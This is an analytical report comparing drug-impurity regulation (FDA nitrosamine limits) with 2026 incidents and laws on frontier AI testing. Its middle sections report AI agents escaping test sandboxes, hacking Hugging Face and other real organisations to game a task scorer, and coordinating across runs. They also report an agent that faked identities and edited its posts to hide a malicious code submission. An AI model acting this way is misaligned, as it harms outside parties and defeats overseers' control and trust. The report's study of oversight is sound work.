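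The calculation is cautious. The FDA used the figure for rats, which tolerated about half as much NDMA as mice. It also assumed daily use for 70 years, and few patients take any drug for that long. If the risk is proportional to the total amount swallowed, a million people who took 96 ng a day for five years would have less than one extra cancer between them.

If a tablet contains several nitrosamines, the company can express each as a percentage of its own limit and add them up. In the FDA's example, a drug contains three, at 45%, 43% and 16% of their limits after three months in storage. Each is within its limit, but the total exceeds 100%, so the drug fails.

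Most of the impurities that form from the drug itself have no animal data. The FDA sorts these into categories by chemical structure, with limits from 26.5 to 1,500 ng a day, according to RAPS's *FDA sets acceptable intake limits for nitrosamines*. A company can argue for a higher limit with laboratory evidence, usually starting with a test of whether the impurity causes mutations in bacteria. Before it will accept 1,500 ng, the FDA also asks for tests in mammalian cells and data on how the body breaks the impurity down.

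### Chemistry in place of trials

A company can measure nitrosamines in the product itself, without recruiting volunteers, setting up a comparison group or waiting for heart attacks to occur, and a failed batch can clearly be traced to the company that made it. In October 2025, Teva recalled more than 580,000 capsules of prazosin, a blood-pressure drug, and The Independent reported that no other company's version was contaminated. In the asthma trials, by contrast, three companies each enrolled nearly 12,000 patients and could not establish whether one inhaler was riskier than another.

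But laboratory tests measure the amount of a carcinogen in a drug, and nobody has counted any resulting cancers. Regulators inferred the harm from studies in rats or, for many impurities, from chemical structure. As with surrogate measures such as the QT interval, this leaves doubt, though more about where to set the limit than about whether a product exceeds it.

The legal basis also differs from that of the other cases. The guidance is not binding, but American law already requires companies to follow good manufacturing practice, which includes testing the ingredients they buy. A drug made in breach of those standards is legally "adulterated", even if it has harmed no one. FDA inspectors can demand the records, and the agency must refuse a new drug if the maker's methods cannot preserve its purity. With nitrosamines, the FDA could explain how an existing duty applied to a newly discovered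 hazard, without needing a new power to order a study.

That duty covers makers of generic drugs, makers of over-the-counter drugs sold without individual approval, and contract manufacturers, all of which earlier class-wide requirements had missed. It also covers products already on sale, which the 2008 diabetes rule had left out.

### Deadlines that slipped

| Type of nitrosamine | Finish risk assessment | Finish testing and submit changes |
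|---|---|---|
| Small molecules such as NDMA | 31 March 2021 | 1 October 2023 |
| Impurities formed from the drug itself | 1 November 2023 | 1 August 2025, eased in June 2025 |

The FDA originally set the first deadline for 1 March 2021, then added four weeks under pressure from industry. Three trade associations met the agency that May to ask for more time, but it refused, according to *Nitrosamine Impurities*, a report on a website about manufacturing standards. Some companies' assessments then left out the nitrosamines that form from the drug itself, and the FDA asked those companies to redo the work.

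The last deadline was the hardest to meet because changing a drug's recipe takes much more work than adding a test to its specification. A new recipe normally requires new storage tests and a study showing that the body absorbs the new version as well as the old. Officials said in April 2025 that the date would stand, according to Lachman Consultants' *FDA Updates NDSRI Implementation Timelines to Request Progress Report* (2025). On 23 June the agency conceded on its website that the date was "not achievable for all approved applications". Companies that could not finish had to report by August which impurities they had found, how much, why, and when they expected to fix the problem.

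The FDA said that many companies had submitted proposals, but not how many had finished. It promised a new timetable, but its *CDER Nitrosamine Impurity Acceptable Intake Limits* still did not include one in April 2026. That month, in the talk *FDA Nitrosamine Updates and Issues Observed*, FDA chemist Liang (2026) listed the faults reviewers were still finding. Some companies tested finished batches without dealing with the cause of the impurities, and some used temporary limits to justify permanent ones.

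Recalls also continued. In June 2026 the American distributor Breckenridge recalled about 374,000 bottles of the antidepressant duloxetine, which Towa had made near Barcelona. According to To Thema Online's *Συναγερμός*, a Greek news report, Spain's regulator had already withdrawn batches from the same manufacturer twice in 2025. IBTimes UK's *Popular Antidepressant Recalled Over Cancer-Causing Chemical, Nearly 370,000 Bottles Affected* reported that Breckenridge had also recalled more than 7,000 bottles in 2024 because of the same impurity. Testing had caught the problem, but two years after the first recall the manufacturer had not reliably prevented it.

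### Whether such small risks justify the disruption

The main criticism is that recalls can do more harm than the impurity. The valsartan recalls contributed to shortages of medicines that prevent strokes, and a patient who suddenly stops taking duloxetine can have withdrawal symptoms within days. In return, patients avoid a cancer risk that may be 1 in 100,000 or less. The benefit would not show up in health statistics, because a few extra cases could not be distinguished from the cancers that people get anyway.

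The FDA has answered mainly by relaxing the limit where a shortage threatens. In August 2020 it let companies keep selling two tuberculosis drugs, rifampin and rifapentine, while they reduced the nitrosamines in them. It did the same for varenicline in July 2021, and by August manufacturers had brought the impurity below the normal limit. For several other drugs the temporary limits have lasted much longer. The FDA's list in April 2026 included these:

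| Drug | Normal limit (ng a day) | Temporary limit (ng a day) | Times the normal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protriptyline (depression) | 26.5 | 3,000 | 113 |
| Fluoxetine (depression) | 100 | 7,200 | 72 |
| Ciprofloxacin (infections) | 1,500 | 12,000 | 8 |
| Rifampin (tuberculosis) | 400 | 3,000 | 7.5 |

By the FDA's method, a patient who took fluoxetine containing the impurity at the temporary limit would use up a lifetime's allowance in one year. That exposure corresponds to about 1 extra cancer in 100,000 people, and untreated depression is far more dangerous, so the exceptions are sensible. They also show how large a safety margin the normal limits have. The FDA was due to reconsider most of the exceptions in August 2026. Emery Pharma's *FDA Recent Updates to the Recommended Interim Acceptable Intake (AI) Limits* reported that the agency had reassessed eight of the nine on its list,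 and the agency has apparently extended at least some of them to August 2027.

The agency has also tried to make compliance cheaper. Its laboratories found that small amounts of antioxidants such as vitamin C can greatly reduce how much nitrosamine forms in tablets. Further studies of four antioxidants suggested that they do not affect how the body absorbs a drug, so for many ordinary tablets, a company that adds up to 10 mg of one of them may be able to skip the usual study in volunteers. But the FDA calls this "a review issue", the same phrase a former official used to explain why companies rarely depart from guidance.

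Regulators disagree about whether short treatments justify higher limits. According to Europa Press' *La AEMPS informa de las nuevas recomendaciones europeas*, the European authorities now allow higher limits for drugs that patients are expected to take for less than ten years. They have also extended the deadline for correcting some longer-term drugs from three years to seven. Liang listed short treatment among the arguments for higher limits that the FDA does not accept, and added that a company cannot rely solely on another agency's limit.

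The European position fits the mathematics better. If risk depends on the total amount swallowed, someone who takes a drug for ten years could have seven times the daily limit, or about 670 ng of NDMA, at the same lifetime risk. The FDA already tells companies to check long-term drugs before short courses of antibiotics because the risk is greater, so it accepts that duration matters. It could reply that patients repeat treatments and take several drugs at once, and that a single limit is easier to enforce. Those are reasons for some caution about the higher limits, but they don't justify holding a week's antibiotic to the same daily limit as a lifelong pill.

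## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026, and how governments responded

Nitrosamines in drugs first looked like one ingredient maker's mistake but turned out to concern every company that makes drugs chemically. In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computer systems of organisations that had no part in the tests, while testers were measuring how well such agents could hack. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. The break-ins could be read as individual developers' mistakes or as a problem that concerns all developers.

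Developers run these tests before they release a model, to learn what safeguards it needs. The tester typically hides a piece of data in a simulated company network and tells the agent to break in and find it. Testers often switch off the filters that block dangerous activity in the public version, so they can measure everything the model can do. This is safe only if the agent cannot reach anybody's real computers.

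### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents in separate test runs found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet without OpenAI's permission. By 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's servers, where they collected login details and some private data. By the time OpenAI's security staff noticed on 19 July, agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems. In late May an internal team had seen agents leaving messages and using the internet, but the leaders who handled a related fault in early July did not understand what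 this meant.

OpenAI then hosted two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, for six days. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass without solving the task. They gained nothing by it, because OpenAI found that its scorer lacked the check they were trying to get round.

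Impossible tasks were an important factor. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in this test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, but Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

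METR's inquiry is the best outside evidence on any of the incidents, but it has clear limits. OpenAI chose which dates and questions the investigators could cover and was able to redact their writing, although METR stated that the redactions removed nothing else important to its conclusions. METR did not check OpenAI's own report. METR had more than a thousand very long records to read, and it used AI agents that it described as often unreliable for much of the reading. It also admitted that, while editing, it had considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

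### One contractor and four developers

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them Claude, Anthropic's model, had entered the real systems of three organisations. All six involved test environments belonging to Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

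In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of that company's data. In another run, software that the model published as a trap ran on 15 real computers in about an hour. In the sixth, the model broke into a company it had found by scanning about 9,000 addresses. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

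Three more developers then reported problems in Irregular's tests. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Meta followed on 5 August. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted a CNN report in which Meta's spokesperson blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving Meta's Muse Spark model internet access.

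Google said nothing until The Wall Street Journal published the story in September. It then confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, once by guessing a password, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google said that Gemini had stopped itself each time, and that the company saw no need for an announcement because its safety checks had worked. Irregular had notified all the affected developers in late July.

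The developers did not disclose the incidents in the order they happened. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April and Google's from May, both before the attack on Hugging Face. Publicity brought out older cases, as it had with torsade, so the run of reports in August shows how much could go unreported, but not that agents had suddenly become more dangerous. For some months, only the contractor that four developers shared was in a position to see the problem in their models.

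### Ten runs out of 122 in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI models, had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the institute ran seven models 122 times. AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread over ten of the runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none had escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

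In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour. They found no harm, though AISI concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

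AISI's report gives enough numbers to compare the models:

| Model | Developer | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five others together | | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the runs were independent, chance would produce so large a gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only about one time in fifty. But one bad run made others more likely, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and accounts that later agents found and used. The five clean models had 44 runs between them, about nine each if AISI divided them evenly, and nine clean runs cannot rule out a true rate as high as 28%.

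AISI also made mistakes in setting up the test. In some runs, a badly written prompt gave the agent the false impression that it could not finish the task within the rules. This can't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because they also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed.

### Whether this is one signal or several

| Developer of the model | Who ran the test | Became public | Outside targets |
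|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face, among others |
| Anthropic | Irregular | 30 July | Three organisations |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | 4 August | Users of the code-sharing site GitHub; the worst attempts failed |
| OpenAI | Irregular | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | Irregular | 5 August | One company |
| Google | Irregular | 18 September | Three companies |

Four of the six rows involve the same contractor, Irregular. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular wrote that every disclosure after 30 July concerned the same issue, which came from a single test scenario and which it had already fixed. If so, the four developers' reports amount to one signal, just as contaminated valsartan from several companies was traced to one ingredient maker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described a fictional target that shared a real company's name, which partly supports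 Irregular's account. But Anthropic wrote that its three incidents involved three different scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that account. Outsiders cannot settle the question. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," a critic named Woodward told The Record, a security news site.

Irregular's error explains why the agents could reach real companies, but it is less clear what the attacks show about the models. Anthropic's prompt told the model to break into things and assured it that nothing was real, so the attack alone is weak evidence of a fault in the model. How each model responded to signs that the target was real is better evidence, and the responses differed. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the system as real in all four of its runs but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 noted in its written reasoning that publishing its trap on the real internet would be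 wrong, then concluded on little evidence that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped, though only after it had broken in. Gemini also stopped, if Google's account is right. Only some Claude models failed to stop, although ETV Bharat contrasted Gemini with a Claude that did not. Models in the same faulty environment behaved differently, much as saxagliptin and sitagliptin did despite belonging to one drug class.

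Irregular was not involved in the other two incidents in the table. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that the company ran itself, and AISI's agents used access that AISI had deliberately left open. ComplexDiscovery, a publication for legal and security professionals, warned against treating the summer's disclosures as repeats of a single escape, because the failures of containment, configuration and authorisation were distinct. It also counted Moonshot AI among the developers involved. The set-ups did differ, but the agents' behaviour in the OpenAI and AISI tests looks rather similar. Both organisations had removed the usual safeguards and set difficult tasks, some of them impossible or apparently so. In both tests, agents targeted outsiders to get the answer, and agents from separate runs found one another and shared what they had.

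Anthropic called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the effort to make a model act as people intend. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Each conclusion fits its own case, but Anthropic's doesn't extend to AISI's test, where nobody had told Mythos 5 that the internet was out of reach and it still tried to deceive real people. However, AISI can't yet say when the agent's reasoning treated its actions as real, or how far it took the situation for fiction.

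So there are probably two signals. The first is Irregular's fault, which affected four developers, had an identifiable cause and called for better control of a supplier. The second is a tendency of capable agents to go beyond their task when they get stuck, and the evidence for it comes from two developers' models in tests run by different organisations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. This suggests the tendency is common, but like doctors' voluntary reports, the count doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. For Meta and Google, the public evidence shows little more than agents carrying out a test against the wrong target. It is not known whether their models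 share the tendency, and a similar uncertainty led the FDA to ask every diabetes drug maker for data.

### What the companies and testers stopped

The first responses came from the organisations that had run the tests. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review began to turn up suspicious records. It also paused some training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents. By the end of August, the company was planning a METR review to follow Anthropic's own analysis of the Irregular and AISI incidents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

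OpenAI locked away the model behind the Hugging Face attack and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also began to require automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and tests that use tools. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The rule in effect covered a class of models defined by capability, but it applied only to OpenAI's own products.

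In late September, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular cut off internet access for every model it tests and does not plan to restore it until it has a better way of containing them. AISI will now grant access only when someone has justified it. These precautions are sensible, but real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may seem less capable than it is. Testing without safeguards can have the opposite effect and make a model seem more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. When OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software that its customers'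 version uses, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The July results are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's agent would do such things.

### Washington's voluntary measures

The White House finished a framework for testing AI models' hacking ability by early August, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The attack did not prompt the order for the framework, which the president gave on 2 June, before any of the incidents became public. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests measure how well a model can attack before its release, and that the government invites developers to take part but cannot compel them. Such tests address the risk that a person uses a model to attack someone. They wouldn't necessarily show whether a model stays within its instructions when a task goes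 badly, which the model in the July attack failed to do. Because they take place before release, they also might not have covered that model, which OpenAI never meant to release.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It too seems to have begun before the Hugging Face disclosure, as Axios reported the same month.

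On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord has no legal force, so it resembles the commitments drug companies made to the FDA before 2008. Auditors might well find a faulty test environment, but the accord does not give them a common test for the models.

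### Brussels asks for answers

In August the European Commission gained the power to demand information under the EU's AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, told Portuguese journalists that it had used this power that month to question all the main AI companies. It asked what safeguards they had, how they used outside experts to test their models, and how they monitored models already on the market. All had replied, she said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the Commission's AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves.

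Press accounts differ on the sequence. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, links the questions about incidents to a 9 October meeting of the Commission's scientific experts and describes an investigation already under way. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* has the more direct account, from Virkkunen herself, who gave the November date in Lisbon and said that information requests always come first and that investigations are possible later.

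She said the Commission had to ask twice because it still lacked a full picture, although companies must report serious incidents to it and had done so. It had learned of some cases from the press. Sometimes, she said, the companies themselves did not seem to know what their agents were doing. Anthropic's review supports her point, since the company's earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. The November questions cover how many incidents there were, which of them affected Europe and what the companies changed afterwards, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also wants to know about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

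None of these American or European measures requires every developer to run the same test. The EU comes closest, because companies with very capable models must have outside experts test them. But the Commission asks each company how that testing was done, and the answers may not be comparable. The FDA had the same problem with the early diabetes trials.

Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have sent EU leaders an open letter, which Uuk summarised on 24 November. They want the Commission to move from asking questions to running its own evaluations and, if necessary, to impose fines and remove models from the market. They also want it to be able to check what developers report about their test results, as the FDA's reviewers could with heart tracings, because the strictest duties now depend on the companies' own declarations.

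## Which public bodies could require a test of every frontier AI model

A drug company runs the tests that the FDA asks for because it needs the FDA's approval to sell the drug. Several governments now have bodies that test AI models, and some get access to models before the public does. None of them decides whether a developer can release a frontier model, the usual legal term for one of the most capable models of its time. The table shows what each body had the power to do in early December 2026.

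| Body | Developers covered | Access to unreleased models | Power to set a test | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Those that sign agreements | Yes, by agreement | None | Nothing |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Those that cooperate | Yes, by agreement | None | Nothing |
| AI Office (EU) | Makers of models with "systemic risk" on the EU market | Disputed | Partial | Fines of up to 3% of world turnover, and limits on sale |
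| California | Large developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Only summaries of risks from internal use | None | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Planned regulator (Australia) | "Frontier AI" companies, still undefined | Not yet settled | Probably, through independent evaluations | "Significant penalties" |

### Testing by agreement in Washington and London

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department, tests models mainly for risks to national security. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security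 Testing*, an announcement by its parent institute, NIST. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

CAISI is therefore well placed to notice the same fault in several companies' models, as the FDA is when it holds ten companies' files. But it sees only what developers choose to show it. Meta, one of the four developers whose models broke into real systems during the summer's tests, was not among the five. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of the agreements, and a developer can decline a test without legal penalty.

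President Trump's order of 2 June, which led to the voluntary tests of hacking ability, directed agencies to design a framework in which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order also ruled out compulsory licensing or clearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

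CAISI's director lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The centre has stopped publishing its evaluations, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

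CAISI's budget is $10 million a year. The centre does its own testing, so it would have to pay for a test of every frontier model from that budget, whereas the FDA orders companies to run trials and the companies pay for them. In June a House committee advanced a bill to give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A basis in law would make the centre harder to close, but would not by itself oblige any developer to submit a model.

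Britain's AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, but it has no statutory powers either. The American order could also leave AISI less time with new models before release. If developers treat it as one of the "other trusted partners", they could give it a model up to a month after they give it to the US government, and AISI would have no legal right to object.

### The EU's general duty to test

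The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. In the text adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. It also requires them to evaluate the models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it does not name a specific test.

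Article 56 provides for a code of practice that fills in the detail. Independent experts finished it in July 2025, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Meta announced that month that it would not sign. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way to meet the same duties. A drug company that departs from FDA guidance is in much the same position. The code calls for signatories to evaluate their models for several kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of human control, but largely lets them choose the tests.

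The Commission can then check what a developer has done:

1. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a model that it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer.
3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, even to the source code, and appoint outside experts.
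4. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation revealed, to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw it from the market.
5. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores such a measure.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission sent its August questions to AI companies under Article 91, and an evaluation under Article 92 could follow if the answers fall short. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific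 adviser to support the testing of models.

The AI Office could come nearest to a class-wide test by spelling out what Article 55 already requires. The FDA did this with nitrosamines when it explained how existing manufacturing law applied to a new hazard. The AI Office could encourage revising the code so that state-of-the-art evaluation includes a named test, for example of whether an agent stays within its instructions when it cannot complete a task. Signatories would be expected to run the test, and other developers would have to show that they had done something equivalent. Under the 2024 text, the Commission could also write common rules itself if the AI Office judged the code inadequate.

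This would be slow and uncertain. Companies help draft the code and can refuse to sign a revision. A developer could also argue that no state of the art exists for such a test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even when they only book a flight.

The AI Office could instead evaluate several developers' models under Article 92 with the same protocol, much as the FDA sent parallel orders to the makers of asthma inhalers. The results would be comparable, and developers that refused could face heavy fines. But the Commission needs grounds for each evaluation, and its own staff or experts would have to carry it out.

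### Whether the Act covers a model before its release

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Article 3 of the Act excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Zhang Ying (2026), writing on the Chinese site Huxiu, concludes that the duties to test, document and report all start at that point. A model that a company never releases may therefore escape these duties, even if it is dangerous.

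The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says it covers a model's whole life cycle. One of her officials gave a narrower account in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules while a company is testing a model, but the Act applies if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. The article says such a broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also treats the question as open.

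The official's argument is hard to reconcile with the text, because a company places a model on the market by supplying it, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke in.

The Commission has better arguments for applying the Act to unreleased models. Its guidelines of July 2025 treat versions that a developer builds from the same large training run as one model, even if some are never sold. The developer's duties for a commercial model could therefore also cover an unreleased research version of it. The Act's introductory recitals also exempt a company's purely internal use of a model only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Using a model to help build the next commercial one might fail the first condition. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot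 assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future ones. This is plausible, because one of OpenAI's commercial models took part in the attack, and an incident involving only a research model would be harder to bring under the Act. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the attack, so no court has yet had to decide whether the Act required it to.

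A class-wide test doesn't depend entirely on this dispute, because the Commission could still rely on tests that developers must complete before releasing a model. Those tests could reveal that a commercial model behaves as the research model did. Only the life-cycle argument would let the Commission require tests of models that are still in the laboratory. If the Act begins to apply when a model escapes, the Commission can demand a report and perhaps impose a fine, but it can't require a test beforehand.

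### State laws on publishing and auditing

California's SB 53, which the state passed in September 2025, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report certain serious incidents.

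A developer that breaks these rules, or its own published framework, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. The original definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death or injury, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

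*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the approach as a response to uncertainty. Companies know the most about their models, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report is sympathetic to the law, and some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic or the state office that receives the incident reports, but it still calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

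Illinois and New York have followed California, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Zhang notes that Illinois's law, SB 315, expressly covers a model's development as well as its release, and that state laws regulate work inside the laboratory mainly through annual outside audits and assessments of internal use. California passed further AI laws in September 2026.

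An audit of this kind is not a common test. Suppose one developer promises to give its agents impossible tasks and count how often they attack outsiders, and another promises only to measure how well its model can hack. An auditor could find that both had kept their promises, but their results would not be comparable. AEI defends the laws by arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Drug regulators did take ten years to accept concentration modelling as the main basis for a QT decision, and an AI test might need revising every few months. A regulator could revise guidance faster than a legislature could amend a law, but none of the three states has a body that controls the release of AI models as the FDA controls the release of drugs.

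### Australia's plan

On 10 November 2026 Australia's government announced that it would legislate compulsory safety rules for companies developing frontier AI. It had learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal in June. The announcement included no draft legislation, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), though some reports called the plan a bill. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls through development and deployment, and report incidents quickly. The government has not said which companies or models the plan would cover, or when it would take effect.

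Australia's AI Safety Institute would do the assessments, and a new regulator would penalise companies that refused them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. If parliament agrees, a testing body like AISI would for the first time be backed by a regulator able to punish developers that kept it out. The government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027 (Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*). A parliamentary committee has since recommended that evaluators get "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems, and suggested that companies training models abroad could satisfy the rules through the network of national AI safety institutes (Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026)). Without such an arrangement, Australia would depend on foreign laboratories letting its evaluators in.

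A bill before the Australian parliament would require certain advanced AI systems to have shutdown controls. Andrew Gee, an independent member, introduced it in September. The Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check* reports that the House has not scheduled further debate.

### Bills before the US Congress

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to a system of advance permission. According to MeriTalk, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial change. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In general, the developer could release the model only after carrying out the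 agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

The bill focuses on people who might misuse a model, so the review might not show whether an agent goes beyond its instructions. The review also wouldn't cover a research model that the developer never plans to release.

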